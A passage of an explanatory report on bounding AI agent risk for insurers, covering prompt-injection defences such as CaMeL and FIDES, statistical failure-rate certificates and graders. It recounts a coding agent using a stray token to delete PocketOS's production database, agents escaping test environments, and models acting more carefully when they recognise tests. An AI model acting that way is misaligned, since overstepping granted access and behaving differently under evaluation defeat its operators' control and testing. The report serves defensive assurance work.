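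1 − 0.95ⁿ.

That comes to 40% for 10 attempts, just over half for 14, 95% for 59 and 99.4% for 100. Each attempt takes the attacker one message.

Real attempts are probably not independent, and this could make the formula wrong in either direction. A filter with no randomness gives the same answer to the same message, so sending a blocked message a hundred times achieves nothing. If 5% of attackers know a trick that always works and the rest know none, an attacker picked at random has a 5% chance of success however often he tries. The retailer may also close an account after the third odd receipt. But attackers learn from failure, so the tenth attempt may have much better odds than the first. The 5% is also usually measured on known attacks, which are a poor guide to what a determined person will write next.

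The available evidence suggests that filters and similar defences work poorly. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attacks always got past a combination of two methods for training models to tell instructions from data. Attacks got past 12 other defences about as easily.

### Separating data from commands

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, limits what a language model can cause when a prompt injection succeeds, but does not make the model itself more resistant to injection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) explains the approach with the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe".

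A planning model sees only that request. It writes a short program that reads today's calendar, has a second model tidy the text, and emails the result to Doe. Ordinary software runs the program and stores the calendar entries in a variable that the planning model never reads. The second model reads the entries but has no tools, so hidden instructions in an entry can only make it return bad text. The email still goes to Doe, because the planning model wrote the recipient into the program before any model saw the calendar. CaMeL also labels each piece of data with limits on where the program may send it.

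According to *NOMOS* (2026), a paper on a rival type of gate, CaMeL cut successful attacks to zero for some models, but it also reduced the number of tasks completed, by an amount that depended on the model. FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft, shows why tasks are lost. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES gives every piece of data two labels. One marks whether the data is trusted, and anything computed from a mixture of trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. The other lists who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

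Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels. Under the strictest policy, an action with consequences, such as a bank transfer, goes ahead only if nothing untrusted influenced it. A message goes out only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents.

Hiding data from the planner makes some tasks impossible. A user might ask the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar. The planner needs some information about the emails to determine whether to add the entry. In CaMeL, the plan can't depend on such results. In FIDES, the planner may open the variable that holds the hidden data, but its whole conversation then counts as untrusted and the checks block most consequential actions. FIDES can also send the second model a yes-or-no question. A "yes" is too short to carry an instruction, so a policy can reasonably let the planner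 act on it, though an attacker can still make the answer wrong.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs 97 ordinary tasks with 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an undefended agent running on GPT-4o, and 20 times against the best probabilistic defence they compared, which has the model first discard any tools it won't need. No attack succeeded when FIDES's label checks were on.

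The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Setting | No defence | Label checks on a basic agent | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The unweighted average task completion rate across the four settings falls from 84% without a defence to 50% with FIDES. Better models recover some of this loss. With OpenAI's o1 in place of GPT-4o, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Many of the lost banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. The checks block these tasks on purpose, because an attacker could hide instructions in a file from outside. A retailer whose customers send in invoices and receipts would lose the same sort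 of work.

The zero also depends partly on how the test was set up. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every data field that any attack in the benchmark used. A real operator has no list of future attacks, so it must either distrust everything an outsider could write, which would probably make the agent fail more tasks, or risk missing a field. The zero also counts only breaches of the policies. An injected email could still cause the agent to produce an empty summary. In one banking task, the agent was supposed to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It changed the password because of the size of a payment, without reading the description, and this broke no policy.

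### Six patterns for restricted agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask what a restricted agent could do. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six design patterns for achieving this, including code-then-execute, for which CaMeL is their example.

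| Pattern | What the developer arranges | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it arrives in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change what goes into a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Get its own document misfiled |
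| Dual model | One model has tools and sees no untrusted text, while another reads the text and has no tools | Corrupt the value that comes back |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which software then runs on the data | Change the text that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the lookup that came before |

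For a customer-service chatbot, they suggest the action selector and context minimisation. The retailer's model might choose between "refund this order", "show delivery status" and "pass to a person", and code would look up the price paid. A customer could still manipulate the model into choosing the refund, but could not increase the amount. For a software-engineering agent, whose job is much more open-ended, the only pattern they suggest is the dual-model one.

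### Approval steps and who writes the rules

Kolluri and colleagues argue that figures like those for AgentDojo undervalue hard limits. Nobody would let an undefended agent move money unsupervised, they say, so in practice a person has to approve each consequential action, and the benchmark ignores that work. They counted approvals in a test with the model o3-mini. An agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without asking anyone. FIDES completed 50.1% without asking, because it needed approval only when a label check failed.

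Prudentia, their own extension of FIDES, completed 59.1%. It gives the planning model the rules, so the model can look for a plan that complies with them instead of having its actions blocked. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. For an email containing a ten-item to-do list, the user then makes one decision instead of approving ten actions. This saves effort, but that one approval also lets through an instruction hidden in the email.

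Limiting the number of approval requests matters because users who see many prompts start approving them without reading, according to research on confirmation fatigue cited by Kolluri and colleagues. An approval step guarantees that somebody approved the request, but not that they read it. If a supervisor at the retailer approves 400 refunds a day, an insurer should ask how many she rejects before giving the step much credit.

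Progent, another system of this kind, checks every tool call against exact rules about tools and their arguments. *NOMOS* cites a reported result in which hand-written rules cut the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 39.9% to 0%. It also gives a weaker result, in which the rate fell from 46.5% to 5.6% and the share of harmless tasks completed fell by 16.7 percentage points. It notes that the public code reproduces only the version in which a language model writes the rules. An insurer inspecting a gate would need to find out who wrote its rules and whether anyone reviewed them.

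### The older engineering version

Engineers used this arrangement long before language models existed. A boiler may have an elaborate controller that adjusts fuel and water, and a separate, simple switch that cuts the fuel when the pressure passes a limit. The switch has its own sensor and does not receive commands from the controller. Engineers can therefore analyse the switch thoroughly, and the safety case no longer depends on the controller working correctly.

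IEC 61508, the main international standard in this field, calls this a safety function and grades it at one of four safety integrity levels. For a function that has to act no more than about once a year, level 1 means it fails between one in 10 and one in 100 of the times it is needed. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 2 means between one in 100 and one in 1,000. If the boiler would exceed its safe pressure once a year without the switch, a level 2 switch reduces that to at most about once a century.

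The hard limit thus has its own failure probability, which is the chance that one of its assumptions is false. The calculation works only if the switch and the controller fail independently. If both read the same broken pressure sensor, the switch doesn't help. A gate that took the refund amount from the agent's own description of the payment would have the same weakness.

Code doesn't wear out, and its faults are there from the start, so for software IEC 61508 prescribes development methods that get stricter at each level and does not rely on a measured failure rate. A retailer that built its gate to the standard could show an insurer how carefully the programmers worked, but it would not have measured how often the gate fails.

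The standards bodies ISO and IEC have extended the approach to AI. Their technical report *Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, the use of AI to design safety functions, and non-AI functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe. A gate around an agent resembles the last of these. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440. The proposed scope of its guidance also includes conventional safety functions around AI, and the vote on a committee draft of the part with worked examples closed on 11 April 2026.

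### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use to run their operations. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* identifies the agent as Cursor, running on the model Claude Opus 4.6, and reports that it was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for tests. According to a report in the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent found a mismatch in its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway. It found an access token, a sort of password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete the volume with a single request. The outage lasted 30 hours.

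A token that worked only in the staging environment would have stopped the agent from deleting PocketOS's production database, whatever the agent tried. A filter for injected instructions would have made no difference, because nobody had attacked PocketOS. VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* attributes the deletion mainly to the token's broad access, weak approval steps and the backup setup. The agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, but this is weak evidence about the cause, since a language model can write a plausible confession to almost anything. Railway later told Business Insider that it had recovered the data, so the lasting damage may have been mainly the outage.

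PocketOS's staging environment was a hard limit of a sort, but the stray token made it useless. AI developers also disclosed in 2026 that some of their agents had escaped test environments meant to contain them, which is further evidence that a limit's effectiveness depends on its configuration.

A company in this position may find that its cyber insurance does not cover the loss. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that cyber policy wording tends to assume an unauthorised intruder. At PocketOS the company's own agent used a valid token, so there was no intruder and possibly nothing to trigger the cover. The argument is plausible but depends on the wording, and a policyholder could answer that nobody had authorised the agent to use that token for that purpose. Settling that dispute after the loss would be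 expensive, and a token with narrower permissions would have prevented both.

### What a limit leaves open

A hard limit restricts which actions an agent can take, but it doesn't ensure that the permitted actions are sensible. With a $500 cap on each refund, the retailer's agent can still make 10,000 wrong refunds of $499, which would cost $4.99 million without violating the guarantee.

The retailer can also cap the daily total. If the gate blocks any refund that would take the day's total above $20,000, the agent can make at most 40 refunds of $499 a day. The cap applies to right and wrong refunds alike, so on a busy day after a faulty product launch it would also block refunds that customers are owed. Any cap low enough to stop most wrong refunds would also stop many right ones.

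Some harms never pass through the gate. For example, the agent can promise a customer something the shop does not offer, as Air Canada's chatbot did. Kolluri and colleagues concede that label checks replace human approval as a defence against attackers but do not help when the model misreads the request. The retailer still needs to measure how often the agent makes such errors.

### Can a whole agent system have more than a probabilistic guarantee?

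Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single check can cover everything an AI agent needs to act safely, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Their example is a care-home robot that a caregiver sends to check on residents in three rooms. Before the robot moves, the first layer checks the plan against the caregiver's wishes and the home's rules, such as keeping cameras out of bathrooms. The second layer checks conditions on the day, and blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there. The third layer stops the robot if a resident steps into the corridor while it is moving.

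Each layer has a contract. If its assumption holds, it delivers its guarantee with some probability, and that guarantee is the next layer's assumption. The probability that the whole system is safe is then a product. If 98% of plans are acceptable, 99% of those meet acceptable conditions, and 99.5% of the runs that remain go without a collision, the system is safe in 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995, or about 96.5%, of runs. If the retailer knows only how reliable each layer is separately, it can add up the failure chances, as in the bound by assumption failure, to get a floor:

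P(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

Bensalem and colleagues also offer a tighter floor, which adds back the chance that each pair of layers fails together, but this formula actually gives an upper limit on safety. Suppose that a fault in a shared language model makes all three layers fail together in 1% of runs, and that they never fail otherwise. Each layer is then 99% reliable, and each of the three pairs fails together 1% of the time. The formula gives 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 + 0.03 = 1, which would mean that the system never fails, although it fails in 1% of runs. An insurer that used the formula as a floor would overestimate safety most when the layers share a weakness, and Bensalem and colleagues themselves warn that layers built on one model may fail together.

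The argument for several layers is convincing for a robot. Whether a whole system can only have a probabilistic guarantee depends on what "safe" includes. If it includes good judgment about what a caregiver meant, nobody can prove the system safe in every case. But "total refunds never exceed $20,000 a day" is also a claim about a whole system, and the gate can enforce it however random the agent is. Bensalem and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that the randomness of language models makes a yes-or-no guarantee for the whole system ill-defined. They accept that yes-or-no certification is preferable where it is achievable, and it is achievable for caps.

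The practical difficulty with layered guarantees is getting the numbers. Each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it, so the usual statistics for independent samples don't apply directly, and the numbers have to be measured again after every model update. Bensalem and colleagues describe their bounds as a target for certification, not as certificates anyone can issue today.

### A maximum loss without a failure rate

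A cap lets an insurer calculate the most an agent can pay out in refunds without test results or an estimate of how often the agent errs. With a $500 limit per refund and 100,000 conversations a year, each with at most one refund, the agent can pay out no more than $50 million a year. A daily cap of $20,000 lowers that maximum to $7.3 million. If a faulty update makes the agent refund everyone who asks and the retailer notices within three days, the event costs at most $60,000 in refunds.

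A hard limit on the agent caps the loss itself, while a policy limit caps only the insurer's share of it. With the hard limit in place, an insurer that would otherwise offer the retailer a $50,000 policy limit against a loss of unknown size could offer $60,000 and cover the whole event, which is closer to what the retailer wants to buy.

If one of the gate's assumptions fails, the maximum loss could rise from $60,000 to the full account balance. The insurer still has to work out how likely that is, and it still needs a failure rate to estimate losses in an ordinary year, when the $60,000 limit holds.

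## Bounds on failure rates from sampled behaviour

Measuring how often the refund agent errs requires sampling its decisions and counting the mistakes. The tester only sends in conversations and reads the replies, so this works on a black box, a system whose insides the tester cannot inspect, such as a rented language model. From the count, the tester calculates a statistical certificate, a bound on the failure probability based on sampled behaviour.

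### The rule of three

Suppose the retailer takes a random sample of 3,000 conversations of the kind its customers start, and reviewers find no wrong refunds. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. At p = 0.1% that chance is about 5%, and at any higher p it is smaller. The 95% upper bound on the failure probability is therefore about 0.1%.

For n clean tests, the upper bound is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so the solution is close to

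p = 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, 300 clean tests give a ceiling of 1%.

When reviewers do find mistakes, testers commonly use the Clopper–Pearson method, which dates from 1934, to calculate an interval for the failure probability. For 10 wrong refunds in 1,000 conversations, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to about 1.8%. At the lower end, 10 or more mistakes would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper end, 10 or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time. The retailer's observed error rate equals its 1% target, but the interval extends above 1%, so the retailer has not shown that it meets the target. With 10 mistakes, it would need a sample of about 1,700 conversations to show that.

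A run of 299 conversations without a failure is the smallest test that can show, with 95% confidence, that an agent's failure rate is below 1%, but good agents often fail this test. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing.

The arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent and that the tester fixed the number of tests and the pass mark in advance. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, a paper on testing AI agents, warn that a rule chosen after seeing the responses needs its own calibration. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure. If the developer runs all 3,000 tests 20 times, the chance of at least one clean record is 64%, and the developer can show the insurer only a clean record. An insurer should ask for the results of every test the developer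 ran.

### Randomised smoothing

A count of failures describes an average over many inputs. Randomised smoothing instead uses counting to guarantee that small deliberate changes to one input won't alter the answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard version of this guarantee for image classifiers in 2019.

The operator makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the top answer, and pB the probability for the runner-up. Then no change to the picture smaller than

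R = (σ/2) × (z(pA) − z(pB))

can alter the result of the vote. Here z is the inverse-normal function. It gives the point on a standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, below which a share p of the curve lies. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, z(pA) is 1.28 and z(pB) is −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, an attacker could change every one by about 3 levels out of 255 without altering the vote.

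Moving the picture a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so each answer's share can't change much. In the worst case, the top answer's share falls from the area under the bell curve below 1.28 to the area below 1.28 − r/σ, and the runner-up's share rises from the area below −1.28 to the area below −1.28 + r/σ. Both shares equal one half when r = 1.28σ, which is 0.64 here.

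The operator has to estimate pA. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the top answer, the 95% lower bound on pA is about 0.88, and R drops to about 0.6.

Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, place this method among those that assume a network's confidence scores follow a bell curve. That seems wrong, because the operator generates the noise to follow a bell curve and the theorem assumes nothing about the network. The method's drawbacks are practical. The guarantee covers only the voting system, so the operator must run the network many times for every answer, and the noise tends to make the network less accurate.

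Researchers have had to adapt the general approach to text because a number cannot be added to a word. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) describes most certification work on attacks against language models as altering the words of a prompt, or the numbers that represent them, and showing that the output stays safe. Such a certificate has the same limit as the safeNLP proofs, because a customer's message may not be close to any of the tested prompts.

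Small risks compound over the turns of a conversation as they do over separate decisions. If each turn is safe with probability at least 99%, whatever came before, the guaranteed minimum probability that every turn of a 50-turn conversation is safe is only 61%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) derives a tighter lower bound by grouping similar stages of a conversation and tracking how the safety margin changes from turn to turn. In its tests on six language models, measured safety was above this bound, as expected if the bound is valid, but this doesn't show that the bound is high enough to be useful.

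### Conformal risk control

Instead of measuring the agent as it is, the retailer can adjust it until it meets a target. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) sets out a method. Say the agent attaches a doubt score to each refund it proposes, and the shop sends every proposal with a score above some cut-off to a person. A lower cut-off is stricter. Write λ for the strictness. In each of n past conversations, the loss at λ is 1 if the agent would have paid a wrong refund without review, and 0 otherwise. The average of these losses is R(λ). The retailer picks the least strict λ for which

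(n/(n + 1)) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ δ,

where B is the largest possible loss in one case, here 1, and δ is the target. The expected loss on the next conversation is then at most δ.

With 999 past conversations and a target of 1%, the condition becomes (mistakes + 1)/1,000 ≤ 0.01. The retailer therefore chooses the least strict cut-off that lets through at most nine wrong refunds among the 999. The added 1 is for the next customer's conversation, which the method counts as a mistake because nobody has seen it yet.

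Ray's certificate for fallible judges has this form. His 5% target could not be met because, with about 18 harmful examples for tuning, the added term alone was 1/19, or 5.3%.

The guarantee requires exchangeability. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which applies the method to automatic controllers, defines observations as exchangeable if reordering them in any way leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If the next conversation were shuffled into the 999 earlier ones, nobody could do better than guess which was new. The new conversation is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its expected loss is their average loss, which the rule keeps at 1% or below. Independent draws from an unchanging mix of customers are exchangeable, but conversations from a quiet January are not exchangeable with those from the week after a faulty product launch.

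The loss must also not rise as the rule gets stricter. That condition fails if a strict cut-off gives reviewers so much work that they begin to approve refunds without reading them. Two recent papers deal with such cases. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a repair that replaces the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that a weaker condition, stability, is enough. Stability roughly means that adding one more conversation to the sample barely affects the results.

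*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit that the 1% is an average over the past conversations as well as the next one. If many retailers each tune a cut-off on their own 999 conversations, their true failure rates will average at most 1%, but about 46% of the retailers could have rates above 1%, and one in ten above 1.4%. A retailer that wants assurance about its own agent should test the chosen cut-off on fresh conversations and compute a binomial ceiling. An insurer that covers hundreds of retailers may be content with the average, because the pure premium is also an average.

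### RoMA and gRoMA

RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) estimates the chance that a random disturbance, such as a scratch on a camera lens, makes a classifier err. An extension, gRoMA, does the same for a whole category of inputs. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes using both for official certificates, with a public authority setting the acceptable failure rate.

For a photograph of a pedestrian, RoMA might generate 1,000 random variations, none of which changes any pixel by more than a set amount ε. It records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer in each. It then checks whether these 1,000 scores follow a bell curve, using the Anderson–Darling test. If they don't, it applies a Box–Cox transformation, which stretches or squeezes the scale, and checks again. If the scores now pass, RoMA takes their mean m and standard deviation s and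 computes

d = (t − m)/s,

where t is the score at which a wrong answer counts as a failure. The failure probability is the share of a bell curve that lies more than d standard deviations above its middle. With m = 0.20, s = 0.08 and t = 0.50, d is 3.75 and the failure probability is about 1 in 11,000.

Counting failures alone could not establish a rate that low. If none of the 1,000 variations failed, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3%, more than thirty times higher. RoMA's extra precision comes entirely from assuming that the bell curve still holds far beyond the observed scores. The Anderson–Darling test can only check those 1,000 scores, which probably include nothing as rare as 1 in 11,000. If the true distribution has a fatter tail than a bell curve, the estimated failure rate will be too low.

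For a whole category, gRoMA draws a random set of images, runs RoMA on each one that the network classifies correctly, and averages the results. It then adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true average. With n images and confidence 1 − α, the one-sided margin is

√(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

For 1,000 images at 95% confidence, this comes to 3.9 percentage points.

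Levy and Perl state that RoMA deviated by less than 1% from exact counting on the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks, but Levy and colleagues describe the experiment differently. They compared RoMA with Exact Count, a program that divides the inputs into ever smaller regions until it can classify each as safe or unsafe. Exact Count finished on six small synthetic networks but reached the 24-hour limit on all five ACAS Xu networks, so there was no exact answer to compare with RoMA's. RoMA took under 16 minutes on each ACAS Xu network.

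On the six synthetic networks, RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact failure rates. But the exact rates ranged from 10.6% to 95.35%, and RoMA's estimate was too low in four of the six cases. In one, it estimated 9.64% when the exact rate was 10.60%. An error of that size matters little for a network that fails a tenth of the time, but it would be far larger than a target failure rate of one in a million.

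Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when its camera detects a pedestrian. They borrow a limit from aviation of one failure per billion hours and divide it among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise. Each cause has a weight ω for how often the car meets it:

P(total) ≈ ω₁P₁ + ω₂P₂ + ω₃P₃.

In an invented example, glare is present 2% of the time and defeats the detector in 1 of every 1,000 images it affects. Scratches are present 0.1% of the time and defeat it in 1 of every 100, and noise is always present and defeats it in 1 of every 100,000. The total failure rate is then 4 in 100,000 images. Levy and Perl give no measured failure rate for any braking system, so the case study is a plan for a test.

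The plan would be difficult to carry out because Hoeffding's inequality, the recommended way to set the sample size in advance, requires about 2.3 billion billion images for a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence. The procedure also starts from images that the network classified correctly, so it does not count a pedestrian whom the network misses in clear daylight. The resulting rate is per image, not per hour, and a camera takes thousands of images an hour.

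The bell-curve assumption causes particular trouble with text. Levy and colleagues tested two versions of BERT, a language model older and much smaller than those in chatbots, which they had trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. When they swapped words for similar ones, the scores followed a bell curve for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores failed the bell-curve test even after the transformation. RoMA still estimated the share of harmless typing errors closely, at 94.44% and 93.94%, compared with 94.61% and 93.84% from an exhaustive count.

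Levy and Perl accept that there can be no formal certificate unless the scores follow a bell curve, however good the estimates look. They suggest narrowing the set of disturbances until the scores do, for instance by certifying against word swaps instead of typing errors. The retailer's customers would still make typing errors, which the certificate would no longer cover.

### Certificates for language models and agents

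Researchers have also begun to certify language models by plain sampling, without assuming anything about the distribution of scores. Wang and colleagues used this approach to bound the chance that a model gives dangerous help at some point in a conversation. For each of 68 goals involving cybercrime or chemical and biological weapons, they generated 100 related but less alarming questions and linked those with similar meanings. Each conversation is a random walk along the links. In one version, the next question tends to be closer to the dangerous goal if the model answered the last one and further from it if the model refused. They sampled 50 conversations for each combination of goal and type of walk. They used GPT-4o to judge the replies and the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate 95% confidence intervals from the counts.

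The table gives the median interval, in per cent, for the walks that adapt to refusals.

| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.5 to 13.7 | 0 to 7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1 to 10.6 | 19.5 to 46.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.1 to 33.7 | 31.8 to 60.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.6 to 40.3 | 39.3 to 68.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.2 to 48.8 | 54.3 to 81.3 |
| Mistral Large | 45.2 to 73.5 | 56.5 to 83.0 |

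The high figures are strong evidence that a model is unsafe, but the low ones are weak evidence of safety, because even with no failures in 50 conversations the upper end of the interval is 7.1%. The test also revealed risks that did not show up in single questions. For Claude Sonnet 4, the certified lower bound for cybercrime was more than five percentage points above the single-question rate in 95 of 160 cases.

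In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) present a programming language for describing such tests. The programmer describes a set of scenes or questions and how often each should occur, and the program draws independent prompts from that set. Using Lumos, they found that Qwen-VL, a model that reads images, gave wrong and unsafe driving advice at least 90% of the time for right turns in the rain. They also combined sampled prompts with the BEAVER verifier and concluded, with 95% confidence, that a small Qwen model has at least a 24% chance of revealing a private email address under hostile prompts.

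All these are lower bounds on the failure rate, and an insurer would mostly want an upper bound. Establishing a low upper bound takes many samples, or a way to make rare failures appear more often. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to make them appear more often. Testers draw replies from a stand-in model that misbehaves more often, and weight each reply by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the stand-in. Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of 1 in 100,000 from the real model and 1 in 100 from the stand-in. Among 10,000 replies from the stand-in, about 100 will be harmful, and each counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimate is 0.1 failures in 10,000 replies, or 1 in 100,000.

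This method estimates the failure rate but does not put an upper bound on it. Levy and colleagues warn that a few replies with very large weights can distort methods of this kind. If the stand-in rarely produces a type of harmful reply that the real model produces, testers may never see it. So far the work covers only single questions to models that answer without a separate reasoning stage.

An agent that can retry needs a different calculation, which depends on whether it keeps its progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a 2024 test in which developers had split a dangerous task into four steps and started the agent ten times at each step. All 40 attempts failed. If a failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, these results give 97.5% confidence that its chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps the steps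 it has completed, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts. When the agent has a small probability p of passing each step, its chance of finishing within B attempts is roughly B × p⁴ if it starts over and (B × p)⁴/24 if it keeps its progress.

The calculation assumes that the agent's chance at each step never exceeds the chance in the test, whatever happened earlier. A hidden condition, such as a faulty setting that makes every attempt in one deployment succeed, can break this assumption. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that their tests don't check it.

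### Model updates and changed inputs

A certificate applies to one version of one system. It no longer applies if the hosting company replaces the model or the retailer rewrites the agent's instructions. The BEAVER results are even narrower. Wadhwa and colleagues verified the models at a single randomness setting, so the guarantee does not cover other settings.

Retesting fixes this completely, and Levy and Perl point out that a black-box method needs only new samples, but retesting costs money. A retailer whose model changes every month and who wants a 0.1% ceiling needs 3,000 reviewed conversations a month without a mistake. Each certificate also has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so over 12 months the chance of at least one wrong certificate can reach 46%. Keeping the chance for the whole year at 5% takes about 5,500 conversations a month without a mistake. The retailer also has to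 know when the model is updated, so its contract with the hosting company should require notice of updates.

Customers change too. If a share w of conversations is of a kind that the tests didn't cover, and the tested ceiling is δ, the overall ceiling becomes

(1 − w) × δ + w,

because nothing rules out failure in every untested case. A retailer with a 1% ceiling that starts to get 5% of its conversations in Portuguese can claim only 5.95%. Small changes can matter as much as a new language. Levy and Perl cite work in which minor changes to the form of a prompt made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests in 5% to 20% of cases.

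Monitoring helps with changed inputs if somebody can recognise them. The retailer could send every Portuguese conversation to a person until it has tested the agent in Portuguese, much as Levy and Perl would have a car stop safely in weather that its certificate doesn't cover. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the conformal method to data that drift, but any such guarantee must weaken as new conversations differ more from the old ones.

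### Unreliable graders

Reading 3,000 conversations is slow, so testers often use another language model as the grader. The certificate then bounds only the rate of failures that the grader detects. If the grader detects 80% of wrong refunds, a ceiling of 0.1% on detected failures means the true rate could be as high as 0.1%/0.8, or 0.125%. That correction is small, but testers need to know the grader's detection rate to make it. A grader that doesn't account for the shop's rule on opened packaging will miss every mistake that involves it.

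People can check a random sample of the conversations that the grader passed, but a strict claim requires a large sample. If they check 300 and find no mistakes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on missed failures among the passed conversations, ten times the 0.1% that the retailer wanted to claim. Supporting 0.1% without trusting the grader at all would take about 3,000 checks, so the grader would save no work. Human checking is practical for the retailer's 1% target, but for much stricter targets the retailer has to rely on evidence about the grader, such as its record on mistakes that testers planted.

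### Tests that the model recognises

Language models sometimes remark in their written reasoning that a conversation looks like a test. Simulated customer complaints can be tidier than real ones, with invented names and order numbers that match no order on record. If the model is more careful when it notices such signs, the test measures only its more careful behaviour. An agent could make no mistakes in 3,000 tests but make them in 2% of real conversations, and another 3,000 tests of the same kind would give the same misleading result and make it look more precise.

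The retailer can avoid the problem for ordinary mistakes by sampling real conversations after they happen. The agent then has no test to recognise, and a count from last week's refunds also reflects the current customers and model. Learning about a mistake a week late is acceptable when it costs $90, but not when an agent could delete a company's database. In that case the developer has to make the tests more realistic without ever being sure that they are realistic enough. Similarly, the prepared starting points in the tests by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues may differ from the situations an agent reaches on its own. They cite work in which estimates built up from separate steps were lower than the agent's real success rate.

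### An adversary who chooses the inputs

A sampled failure rate applies to conversations drawn at random. An attacker who has found a message that works will send it again, so the failure rate in that attacker's conversations may be close to 100%. For this reason, Levy and Perl make no claim about deliberate attacks.

Testing with attacks helps, but it doesn't restore the upper bound on the failure rate. Wang and colleagues sampled conversations from a simulated attacker who adapts to refusals, so their intervals apply only to that attacker, and one with better ideas could succeed far more often. Such testing does give reliable lower bounds, since each success proves that an attack exists, but failing to find an attack is weak evidence that nobody else will. Monitoring can reveal an attack in progress and limit repeats, but by then the first attack has already succeeded. Randomised smoothing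 holds against every attacker who stays within its radius, but an attacker writing to a refund agent has no reason to do so.

An insurer can therefore use a sampled failure rate to price the mistakes that the agent makes with ordinary customers. For theft by an attacker, the retailer's $20,000 daily cap is a more reliable basis, because it doesn't depend on who is writing the messages.

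## Rare failures and the record of driverless cars

If the retailer tests 3,000 conversations and finds no mistakes, it can claim a failure rate of at most 0.1%. To claim a rate of one in a million, it would need 3 million tests without a mistake, and some systems have to meet far lower rates. Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago.

### The billion-hour target

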